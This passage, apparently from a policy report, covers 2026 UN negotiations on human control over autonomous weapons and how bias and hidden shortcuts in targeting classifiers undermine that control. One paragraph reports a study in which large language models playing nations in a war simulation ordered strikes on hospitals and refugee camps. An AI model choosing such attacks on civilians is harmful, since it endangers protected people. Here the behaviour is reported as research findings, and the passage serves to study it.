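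According to the United States, Ireland was concerned that a long time might pass between a person's judgement and the weapon's effects. Panama supported the Irish wording, arguing that human control was why the group was created and was necessary to establish who is legally responsible for a violation. Bangladesh feared that "directly or indirectly" would allow human involvement to become "merely remote or procedural", and that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. Nigeria also did not want "indirectly" to permit nominal human involvement.

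Pakistan made the most precise objection. It argued that a state could satisfy the paragraph by determining in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Pakistan distinguished care, which is a standard of conduct, from capacity, which is an ability to act. A commander can be very careful about launching a munition and still have no way to stop it.

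Pakistan also warned that "control" without "human" might suggest that a machine could control itself. This concern was plausible, because Finland, which was ready to accept the chair's wording, told the same meeting that a system's onboard intelligence and "self-control" could abort an attack at any point in the authorised operation. Finland reasonably pointed out that weapons reach a moment after which people can no longer call them back, but Pakistan and several others wanted the text to rule out counting a machine's ability to abort as human control.

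Norway tried to bridge the two sides. It read the chair's wording as suggesting that a determination before activation is always enough, which conflicts with the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. It proposed that people keep the capacity to put their judgements into effect, "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". If the law requires a judgement at a certain moment, people must be able to apply it to the weapon then, but this need not mean that someone can always intervene. An air-defence gun that fires for ten seconds might therefore need no further decision, while a munition that spends two hours above a road probably would need one.

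### Control over effects

Although the ICRC wants a treaty, it rejected the demand for direct control. It told the group that IHL does not necessarily require direct human control over a weapon system itself, but does require people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means users must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The ICRC would apply this requirement by excluding the weapons that are hardest to control and restricting the rest.

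This position allows the munition without a radio link, at least over the watched desert. But the measures in the chair's list matter more if nobody has to control the weapon directly. The ICRC therefore insisted that all of them are required and that only the details vary from case to case. It wanted to restore the limit on the number of engagements, which the chair's September suggestions had dropped, and a limit to targets that are military objectives by nature.

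Canada and Australia disagreed that every measure should apply in every case. Israel wanted to introduce the list with the words "can include, where appropriate", and described the measures as practical tools for complying with IHL.

The United States said that three measures are always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the weapon's anticipated effects, and limits on civilian harm. It even considered the chair's clause on limiting effects too weak, because people need to actually limit a weapon's effects as the law requires, not just be able to. For measures later in an attack, though, it wanted to add the condition that people would redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, or otherwise monitor and intervene, "to the extent feasible".

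Feasibility is already part of the law on precautions, and the condition makes sense when the enemy has jammed the weapon. The condition is less reassuring if a manufacturer leaves out the radio link to save money and the commander then says intervention was not feasible. It can protect people only if someone also asks whether it was feasible to build the weapon with a link or to choose another weapon for the attack.

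### What governments wanted to protect

The United States also uses the language of judgement in its own policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Since "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the situation, this does not necessarily require a person to approve each target. A commander might exercise enough judgement by deciding where and when to activate the weapon.

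On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update to the directive to account for advances in AI. In his memo, he also told the department to adopt AI systems that respect the chain of command. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that a more basic problem is that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A dispute with Anthropic, which supplies AI to the government, raised the question of who decides how the military may use such technology. AP reports that Anthropic asked for contractual assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company must allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. His answer is consistent with the position of the American delegation in Geneva, which treated control as a way of complying with existing law and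 resisted restrictions that went beyond it.

Russia agrees that human control is important for complying with IHL, but believes each state should decide what form it takes. It told the committee preparing the Review Conference that existing law applies fully and that it saw no convincing argument for further preventive restrictions. It also claimed that LAWS could reduce some of the harm that IHL is meant to prevent. This might be true of a weapon that recognises targets more accurately than a frightened soldier does, but it would not justify giving a state the final say on whether its own controls are sufficient.

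China supports a stronger phrase on human control than the United States does, but fewer specific requirements than the ICRC. In September it called human control a core element and, like Pakistan and Mexico, supported going back to "human judgment and control". But it found the limits on scale, duration and area too restrictive, arguing that forces can comply with the law in different ways in different battles, and asked to keep only the reference to types of targets. It also objected that the clause on mission parameters left no room for people to give a system reliable authorisation to make changes. In 2021 Human Rights Watch had listed China among states seeking new law, with the qualification "on use only".

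Türkiye explained its reservations shortly before the group adopted its report. Because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, it did not want the word "must" to bring in obligations it had never accepted. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the group that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. It opposed using the group's work as the basis for a treaty. It also said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data, so outsiders could not rely on this text for the access they would need to check how a weapon had learned to recognise targets.

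Among the states seeking a treaty, Austria argued that common rules are needed to avoid numerous national interpretations that might undermine the law. Sri Lanka was concerned about prosecuting war crimes, which require intent and knowledge. It thought these would be very difficult to attribute to a commander if control became a technical exercise. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. Support for negotiating grew during the group's mandate. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 full parties to the CCW. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but the convention requires consensus.

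### The report the group adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of Saturday 5 September, but kept Friday as the official date. The text was not yet public when AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) appeared. The following week, In den Bosch summarised it for the committee preparing the Review Conference. According to the United Nations transcript, he said it contains a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, an explanation of how people exercise them, and relevant measures. Italy added that people may exercise control directly or indirectly. Supporters of the new word order therefore got the phrase "control and human judgement", and control no longer had to be direct.

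According to Human Rights Watch, the final negotiations removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design and development and to ethical considerations. A weapon is predictable if its users can foresee what it will do, and reliable if it consistently performs as it should. It is explainable if people can find out why it treated something as a target, and traceable if they can reconstruct afterwards what happened and which decisions led to it. According to the United Nations transcript, one delegation had earlier in the session welcomed three of these four terms as a foundation for meaningful human control, and also wanted testing to address possible algorithmic bias.

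Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, but does not say which government was behind each deletion. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Panama regretted the loss of some of the guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice.

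Some of what was lost may remain under other wording. In den Bosch said that the risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. This requirement comes close to predictability, but it does not replace explainability or traceability, because someone can know from tests that a classifier wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in twenty without being able to say why it flagged a particular vehicle.

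France also listed missing elements, including limits on a system modifying its mission parameters and legal reviews for modified systems. Delegates had disputed the limits on changing mission parameters all week. The United States saw practical and legal problems with them, while Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL. Belgium had wanted a stricter clause that let only a human operating the system approve a change, and not, for instance, an employee of the manufacturer. Türkiye was still stating for the record how it understood a paragraph on mission parameters on the last afternoon, so delegates seem to have removed or greatly weakened the clause in the final hours.

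The United States said the group just needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications. Both gaps matter for weapons with learned components. A state could approve a weapon and then retrain its classifier on images from a new front, and no agreed element would call for another review, although Article 36 of Additional Protocol I may require one from parties to the Protocol.

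Accounts also differ somewhat on how far the report narrowed the applicable law. Human Rights Watch says the report now covers only IHL. In den Bosch's phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict" sounds wider and resembles a compromise the United States had proposed. Norway had said during the debate that this phrase would include human rights law wherever that law applies in war.

The report created no new obligations. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". A government could therefore join the consensus on control and human judgement without saying whether it would accept a binding rule on either.

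### The Review Conference of November 2026

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability. Campaigners also wanted a deadline. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new, legally binding protocol to the CCW. United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as his target for an agreement.

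The parties met in Geneva from 16 November and finished after four in the morning on Saturday the 21st. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a short timeframe, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and negotiators then spent hours overnight arguing about a few words. The conference president told reporters that some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the agreed replacement was "develop", while WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that it was "elaborate".

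The resulting mandate gives the GGE two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, which could include a binding protocol. This goes further than the previous mandate, under which the group only formulated elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate one. Both descriptions are accurate, since the group may now recommend a treaty but any party can still block that recommendation.

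States are much more willing to support a treaty in the General Assembly, which does not need consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) records that in December 2024 the assembly adopted a resolution on LAWS by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In October 2026 the assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved another resolution, which the ICRC described as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. These votes do not oblige any state to accept binding rules, and many of the states that took part do not make these weapons.

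Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the CCW. Governments negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way. South Africa wants negotiations but warned against moving them out of the CCW, and South Korea stressed the need to keep all the major states involved. A separate treaty could require much stricter human control, but Russia, the United States and Israel could stay out of it, as they have with the mine ban.

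## How does bias get into a weapon's targeting functions?

Data sets, which the December 2025 draft singled out as a source of bias, are only one way systematic error can get into a targeting classifier. People can also skew its mistakes when they decide what it should look for, label its examples, set its threshold or use it in places its developers never considered.

*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI background paper by Blanchard and Bruun (2024), groups the causes under three headings. Bias in society is existing unequal treatment, which the data record. Bias in data processing and algorithm development comes from developers' choices and assumptions. Bias in use appears when forces deploy a system in a place or way that its developers did not anticipate. SIPRI's longer 2025 report, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian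 Law*, keeps this scheme.

Both publications use "bias" only for unfair treatment of people. In a neutral sense, a weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank is biased towards that tank, and its users would want it to be. The narrower definition matches governments' concerns, but it can distract from mistakes about buildings and vehicles, which kill the people inside them.

### Deciding what to look for

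Bias can first enter through the choice of what counts as a target. A type of radar is fairly simple to define, but fighters who wear no uniform are much harder. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes a hypothetical model that looks for people who are of fighting age, male, and connected to somebody in Hamas's political, military or administrative apparatus. The last attribute could apply to a tax clerk's brother. Such a model might find every man who fits the description and still give an analyst very little evidence of whether the law permits an attack on him. Ordinary testing would not reveal the problem, because the test data would be labelled using the same description.

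Lavender is a decision-support system that Israeli forces reportedly used in Gaza to propose people as targets. The reports rely on anonymous intelligence officers, and the Israeli military has denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives (The Washington Times, 2024). According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the allegations, the military had previously authorised assassinations only after thoroughly establishing that someone was a senior operative, but became much less selective after the attacks of 7 October 2023. All six officers in the Guardian's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, said that Lavender identified potential "junior" operatives. If they are right, a human decision to target junior operatives as well put thousands more people at risk, even before counting any software errors.

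### Examples and labels

A classifier learns from the examples its developers can get. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article in Defense One, armed forces may have plenty of overhead imagery but very little from other angles. They also can't photograph Russian or Chinese missiles as easily as a car company can photograph pedestrians.

Other gaps reflect social biases. SIPRI warns that a system may identify black people as threats more readily if developers collect pictures of terrorists from the internet and the media have published more pictures of dark-skinned terrorists than of white ones. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of software that is meant to recognise protected buildings but treats Western architecture, such as that of churches, as typical of civilian buildings everywhere.

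Some of the most important situations for a weapon to recognize, such as surrender, are uncommon, so a dataset may contain few examples of them. At a SIPRI workshop in February 2025, experts discussed a hypothetical loitering munition that attacks people unless they raise their arms above their heads. Several participants objected that people signal surrender differently in different cultures. The munition would then spare people who surrender in the way its developers expected and attack others who are equally entitled to protection.

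Training labels are a separate source of bias. Analysts preparing drone footage might mark groups of young men with rifles as hostile, but as Bruun and Bo point out, men in some cultures carry rifles for hunting or at celebrations. A model trained on thousands of clips labelled this way cannot distinguish the analysts' assumption from fact. Lavender's training data reportedly included some Palestinian civil defence workers. If they were labelled as militants, the model may have learned to treat a rescue worker's phone contacts and movements as signs of membership in a militant group.

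### What stands in for combatant status

No sensor can detect that someone is a combatant, so developers have to use proxies, which are measurable things that tend to accompany combatant status. Use of prepaid phone cards is one possible proxy for belonging to an armed group, but Bruun and Bo observe that migrant workers may use them heavily too. Behaviour is just as unreliable. A system trained on data that included few people with disabilities might classify a deaf man as hostile because he keeps walking after a shouted warning.

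Age, sex and race can also serve as proxies, whether or not anyone intends it. Deleting them from the data doesn't necessarily help, because models find patterns that developers are unlikely to notice. A model that isn't given a person's sex may be able to infer it from height, clothing, gait or daily phone location data.

A person's sex can make a system more likely to treat them as a target or to overlook them as a civilian. Armed forces were treating men of a certain age in a certain place as lawful targets before they had machine learning, and a model trained on their records may continue the practice. Women, children and people with disabilities face a greater risk of being overlooked when software estimates how many civilians are near a target. Blanchard and Bruun draw here on Katherine Chandler's research for UNIDIR, *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021), and on a 2024 essay for the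 ICRC by Ingvild Bode, who studies military AI at the University of Southern Denmark. Estimates based on data that treat the male body as typical can be wrong about what a blast does to other people, and a detector trained on data without wheelchairs may miss the people who use them. Phone data can lead to both kinds of error in the same town, since a man can become a suspect because of the type of phone he owns, and a street can appear empty because few people there own phones.

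Weapons also use proxies to identify objects. The SIPRI workshop considered munitions that recognise weapons stores and temporary command centres by their shape, layout and building materials. Command centres are harder to identify because only their use makes them military, and the system has to infer that use partly from people coming and going. A system that doesn't account for local religious practice might mistake worshippers arriving at a house for staff arriving at a headquarters. Similarly, a pickup with a steel frame for carrying pipes can look, from above, much like one with a machine gun. In any district where well-drillers are common, drivers of such pickups would bear most of the errors.

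### One threshold, unequal errors

Even with a carefully trained classifier, somebody has to set the threshold for positively identifying a target. Sylvia (2025) notes that this threshold affects how discriminate a whole campaign is. It also affects how unevenly the mistakes are distributed.

The classifier described earlier wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian vehicles in one province and 15 per cent in another, where farmers drive old army lorries. Suppose its users raise the threshold and the rates drop to 0.5 and 6 per cent. Drivers in both provinces would be safer, but a civilian in the second province would go from being seven and a half times as likely to be flagged as one in the first to twelve times as likely. If the users knew that the provinces differed, they could set a stricter threshold for the second province alone, but they would then miss more military vehicles there.

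Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, so whoever chose the cut-off also chose roughly how many people would be on the list. The Lieber Institute, citing the press reports, says the system made at least 37,000 recommendations in six weeks, with an error rate of 10 per cent. If those figures are right, about 3,700 names were wrong. Yuval Abraham's original report for +972 Magazine, *‘Lavender’*, also says the system sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. The 10 per cent figure does not show how unevenly such errors were spread across the population.

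### New theatres and old information

A clear military example of distribution shift comes from an experimental US Air Force program. Developers trained it on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When it was given data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One that the program was 90 per cent confident in its answers, and he blamed the training data. The confidence score comes from the same training as the mistake, so a high score is poor evidence that a system is still operating in familiar conditions.

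Moving a system to another war is a bigger change than altering the angle. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in imagery and other intelligence, recognised people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy in early combat trials. Ukraine was its first test in a conventional ground war, and The Kyiv Independent reported mixed results. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data from 2024 that put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60 per cent overall and below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The tests probably differed too much to show that Maven got worse. The drop in bad weather matters more, because Maven would make more errors in regions with months of cloud or dust.

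Bias can also arise when the population changes but the system is not updated. SIPRI cites evidence that people with disabilities make up around 16 per cent of a population in peacetime and up to 30 per cent during a conflict. Software that relies on pre-war data would overlook more and more people with disabilities as the war went on.

Information about a single building can go out of date in the same way. On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on land that had once belonged to a military compound. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, relays Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. An analyst had reportedly noticed changes at the site by 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The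 available reporting does not show that AI chose the school, but any software that used the database would have started from the wrong label, even if it was good at recognising playgrounds in images.

### When past strikes become training data

Errors can also reinforce themselves. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a dataset may accurately record where forces have targeted terrorist cells in a region and still be skewed, because the forces watched some places more than others.

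Suppose two valleys have equal numbers of fighters, but drones spend four times as long over the first and so find about four times as many targets there. A model trained on these records rates the first valley as more dangerous. The imbalance persists if planners then assign flights in proportion to past finds, and it grows if they send most flights to the valley with more finds. Either way, civilians in the first valley are exposed to more false alarms because drones spend more time watching them.

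The way a force records the outcomes of its strikes can make bias worse. If it records the dead as fighters unless someone proves otherwise, its wrong strikes enter the next training set as correct ones. The retrained model would be more likely to repeat the mistake, and would also get a better test score for doing so. Decision-support software that learns from its users can also pick up bias from them. If an analyst mostly approves strikes on young men from one ethnic group, the software learns to suggest more strikes on such men.

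### What anyone has measured

Almost no error data from fielded weapons are public. Armed forces do not publish how often autonomous weapons have struck the wrong target, or how those errors divide by sex, ethnicity, type of vehicle or district. The figures for Maven are overall averages for a decision-support system. There is good reason to expect most of the mechanisms above in weapons, but so little weapons data is public that the supporting measurements come from elsewhere.

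The best-known examples of bias come from civilian face software and are now mainly of historical interest. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The highest error rate was 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms, and many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that the training data were at least partly responsible.

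Those numbers do not describe current software, and they certainly do not transfer to weapons. A thermal camera two kilometres away may not register skin colour, but it will register a rifle-shaped object or a particular way of walking. With weapons too, a gap between groups can be found only by testing the groups separately.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports a more recent test for regional bias in large language models, which armed forces are considering for planning. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 played six anonymous nations in a simulated air conflict, choosing up to three actions for each nation from a list of 30 in each of 14 turns. The scenario was identical in every game except for its setting, which was the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Each model played ten games per region, for a total of 90.

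All three models ordered strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps. Gemini did so in 16.7 per cent of its games, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA in 66.7 per cent. The region made no statistically significant difference to these strikes. It made some difference for dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which Gemini attacked 1.82 times as often in the Middle East as in the South China Sea (95 per cent confidence interval 1.25 to 2.65). LLaMA attacked such targets about 1.5 times as often in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea.

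This is weak evidence of regional bias. Ten games per region are too few to rule out moderate differences, and Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many attack options may have encouraged aggression. He also had no human players for comparison. Newer models have replaced the three he tested, and the study concerns planning advice, so it does not directly apply to a weapon's image classifier. The study gives stronger evidence that the choice of model mattered much more than the region.

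### Are soldiers any less biased?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has long argued that autonomous weapons might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because machines can be built without fear, anger or the human tendency to ignore evidence that contradicts expectations. He cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines reported mistreating civilians, and fewer than half agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. Bruun and Bo also accept that bias in military decisions is much older than AI.

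On this view, machine bias is easier to manage than human bias. In an afternoon, testers can show a classifier 10,000 pictures of lorries under identical conditions and calculate its error rate for each province, which nobody can do with a soldier. If the error rates differ, developers can retrain the model and update every copy, whereas discovering that one sergeant distrusts men in a certain style of dress does not change the other sergeants.

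This is a good argument for testing, but it does not show that today's machines are less biased. In the Pentagon data that Livingstone cites, human analysts identified objects correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for Maven. Newer software may well do better. The comparison also covers only accuracy, and a more accurate system can still be more biased.

The usual reply is that a single model repeats the same error wherever it is used. Suppose that soldiers and a classifier each mistake 5 per cent of farmers for fighters, and that every farmer passes ten checkpoints. If the soldiers' errors are independent, each farmer has about a 40 per cent chance of being misjudged at least once. If the classifier's error depends on a fixed feature, such as the type of lorry a farmer drives, it misjudges the same 5 per cent of farmers at every checkpoint and never misjudges the rest.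 The expected number of errors is the same. If a single error is fatal, the classifier would kill fewer farmers, but all of those killed would share that feature, and checking its decisions with a second copy of the software would not save any of them.

Soldiers can share biases too. They hear the same briefings and rumours and hold some of the same prejudices, and an order to treat all men of military age as suspects can give an entire army the same bias. But copies of a model agree much more closely than even well-drilled troops do. Some soldiers will recognise a wedding, but if a model was trained without examples of weddings, every copy will misread every wedding until somebody corrects the model.

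A model's owners can correct its bias only if they know who its victims really were and sort the errors by group and place. Bruun and Bo warn that collecting more representative data may require more surveillance of local people, and Human Rights Watch (2024) already objects that Israel's tools in Gaza depend on systematic surveillance of all its Palestinian residents. Owners must also be willing to look for errors. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of any process for correcting the model there while it was in operational use. Livingstone reports that the US command responsible for the Middle East had a team of ten assessing civilian casualties, and that the Pentagon cut it to one person in the month the war with Iran began.

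## Can people control a weapon whose errors they cannot foresee or explain?

If a commander knows that a classifier often mistakes old army lorries for military trucks, she can keep the weapon away from districts where farmers drive them. Most of the biases described so far would be harder to spot, because developers may not know about them and a good test score can hide them. The person who launches the weapon may therefore not know whom it is likely to hit by mistake.

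### Predictability and understandability

Holland Michel's UNIDIR study *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) discusses two properties that military AI should have. It should be predictable, meaning that it does what people expect, and understandable, meaning that it does so "for intelligible reasons".

A weapon can be explainable but unpredictable, or the reverse. The artillery officer understands how her radar-seeking munition works, but she can't predict who will be near the radar it hits. A classifier that has passed thousands of tests in one harbour may be predictable there even if its developers can't say which features of a ship it relies on.

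Understandability becomes more important when a weapon is used outside the conditions in which it was tested. Developers who know that a classifier relies on the shape of a tank's turret can guess that branches laid over the turret will confuse it. A test score of 95 per cent alone would give them no basis for that guess. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) adds that predictability and understandability both vary with the user and the surroundings. A weapon that its engineers can predict on a test range may be unpredictable to a lieutenant using it in a city.

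Human Rights Watch urged the GGE, without success, to restore a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable and explainable to those responsible for its use.

Training makes learned components opaque. If a programmer writes a rule, people can find the line of code that produced an output. A trained classifier may instead contain millions of numbers that all contribute to each output. Anyone with access can read every number, but usually no single number represents a feature such as a turret or a gun barrel. Connecting several such systems makes the result even harder to explain. Cummings (2026), writing for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, says that the vast majority of AI in weapons still follows handwritten rules, though there are significant efforts to add learned components.

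### How a classifier can pass its tests for the wrong reasons

Researchers call a feature a shortcut when a classifier relies on it rather than on the object itself, as with mud in the pictures of military vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured shortcuts in software that recognises vehicles in radar images, a task close to one that a weapon might perform.

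For more than 25 years, researchers have tested such software on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. Modern networks identify about 99 per cent of the vehicles correctly. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground, then trained and tested a network on what remained. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, a 2023 paper on the same images, links the effect to the texture of the ground and the brightness of the vehicles relative to it.

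A newer set of images covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five places. Shaya trained a network on images from two of the places, and it scored 97 per cent on other images from those two but only 23 per cent on images from the remaining three. When he blanked out everything except the vehicle, in both training and testing, the score in the three unfamiliar places rose to 31 per cent. The background therefore caused part of the drop, but not all of it.

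Shaya also tested a network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the first network on the ordinary MSTAR test but scored 79 per cent with the vehicle removed, so it was better at using the background. Someone comparing only the ordinary scores would have missed this difference. The study is a preprint by one researcher using public images, and armed forces may have better data. But the same problem could arise in any test whose images come from the same places as the training images.

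Even without a misleading background, training from different starting numbers produces different classifiers. Many of these may have almost the same error rate on data like the training data, so a test that measures only that error rate can't distinguish them. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which fixes the starting numbers, in systems for images, medical scans, language and health records. Models with equivalent scores on ordinary tests behaved differently on harder ones. The models they used are now old, but this limitation of testing still applies.

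A weapon's retrained classifier could therefore match its predecessor's score but fail in a different district. A commander who had learned over several months where the old version made mistakes might then rely on knowledge that no longer applied.

Confidence scores may not give a warning either. A standard classifier scales its scores so that they add up to one across the categories it was trained to recognize. If it was trained on ten types of vehicle and has no option for "none of these", its scores must still add up to one when it is shown an eleventh type, and one of the ten may get a high score. The Air Force program's confidence was far higher than its accuracy.

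In a related experiment, Shaya trained a network with images of 30 vehicle types from two angles and ten other types from only one. When he tested it on those ten from the missing angle, 45 degrees away, it recognised them 9 per cent of the time and mistook them for one of the other 30 types almost 90 per cent of the time. It did much better on the 30 types, so a user could easily have thought that it worked well at that angle. Shaya calls the mistakes confident but doesn't report the confidence scores, so the experiment mainly shows which types the network confused.

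### From hidden bias to lost control

These failures support an argument that a hidden bias takes away control:

1. To control a weapon's effects, people must be able to anticipate them in the circumstances of the attack.
2. To anticipate the effects of a weapon that selects its own targets, they must know roughly how often it will be wrong about the people and objects it may meet there.
3. A hidden bias makes the weapon wrong more often about some of those people or objects, and its users do not know which.
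4. People who use a weapon with a hidden bias therefore can't properly anticipate its effects, and to that extent they do not control them.

If testers tried the classifier on equal numbers of civilian vehicles from two provinces, and it wrongly flagged 2 per cent in the first and 15 per cent in the second, the average would be 8.5 per cent. A commander who was told only that average and sent the weapon to the second province would expect about 85 false matches for every 1,000 civilian vehicles, but there would be about 150. She might have refused to launch if she had known the rate for that province.

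The first step is fairly uncontroversial, since several governments that oppose a treaty agree with the ICRC that people must anticipate a weapon's effects. The second is easier to dispute. The commander wouldn't need to know how the errors were distributed if the error rate were extremely low for everyone, or if the weapon were used over the watched desert, where there would be no civilians to hit. The argument therefore applies to places where the weapon may meet people or objects it must not strike, and where nobody has shown that its errors are rare for all of them.

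Control also depends on whether people can still do something after launch.

| | People can act in time | People cannot act after launch |
|---|---|---|
| **They know the error pattern** | They can restrict where the weapon operates and check the cases it tends to get wrong | They can restrict targets, area and time before launch |
| **They do not know the error pattern** | They can stop a wrong strike only if other evidence reveals the mistake | They control the launch, but not who or what the weapon hits by mistake |

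If people know about a bias, they can often manage it without a better classifier. Shaya suggests a simple rule: the system should refer an image to an analyst when it has no training images of a possible vehicle type from a similar angle. The system can apply this rule because its radar's angle is always known. Davidovic and Regan (2023) recommend in *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* that armed forces introduce such weapons gradually and within clearly defined operating limits. Limits like these make a weapon less useful, so a commander under pressure will have reasons to loosen them.

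An operator who can intervene but doesn't know when the system is likely to err has a much harder job. The journal article *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* points out that these systems tend to fail outside the conditions their developers planned for, and that operators may struggle to tell when this has happened. If the software flags fifty vehicles in an hour, the operator has no reason to check one more closely than another.

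People may also know that a weapon will fail without knowing how. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, describes failures of autonomous systems as "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". This knowledge is a reason to take general precautions, such as setting a smaller search area, but it does not help a commander decide which of two villages to avoid.

### A weapon that responds to a proxy

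A hidden bias affects tracking and tracing differently. Tracking requires a weapon to respond to the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires someone to understand the weapon and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a drone attacks people who carry long, rifle-shaped objects. The legal reason for attacking them would be that they are fighters, but the drone responds to the shape of what they carry.

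One can test for tracking by changing one fact at a time. The drone ignores a fighter who swaps his rifle for a radio, although he is still a lawful target, and it attacks a shepherd who picks up a stick, although he has done nothing to lose his protection. It therefore fails the tracking test wherever shepherds carry sticks. It might pass on a stretch of front line with only soldiers, if it could also recognise those who were wounded or surrendering.

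If a programmer wrote the rule about long objects, an officer could work all this out before launch. But if the drone learned the rule, people may not know that it responds to long objects, in which case they cannot predict where it will pick out the wrong people.

The tracing condition is easier to satisfy, because it only requires someone to be in a position to understand what the weapon may do. A developer who could have tested each province separately, but reported only an average, was in that position. So is a commander who knows that the tests covered one province and launches in another, much as a drunk driver can't foresee which pedestrian he will hit but knows that driving drunk is dangerous. A hidden bias can therefore take away control over who is hit while leaving somebody responsible for the decision to launch. But if everyone involved tested the weapon properly and no feasible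 test would have revealed the bias, it may be impossible to find anyone who meets the tracing condition for that mistake.

### Is tested reliability enough?

Commanders already rely on many things they cannot explain. A gunner doesn't need to know the chemistry of propellant, a dog handler can't say how a dog distinguishes explosives from soap, and a sentry can't explain how he recognises a face. If experience and testing justify relying on these, it seems unfair to require that a classifier be explainable.

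In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to require more of it where mistakes would be worse. He also thinks commanders may assume that the systems their state issues are lawful within the limits the state sets. But he says a system might get the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons and later apply the same logic with disastrous results, as happened on a small scale with Shaya's networks.

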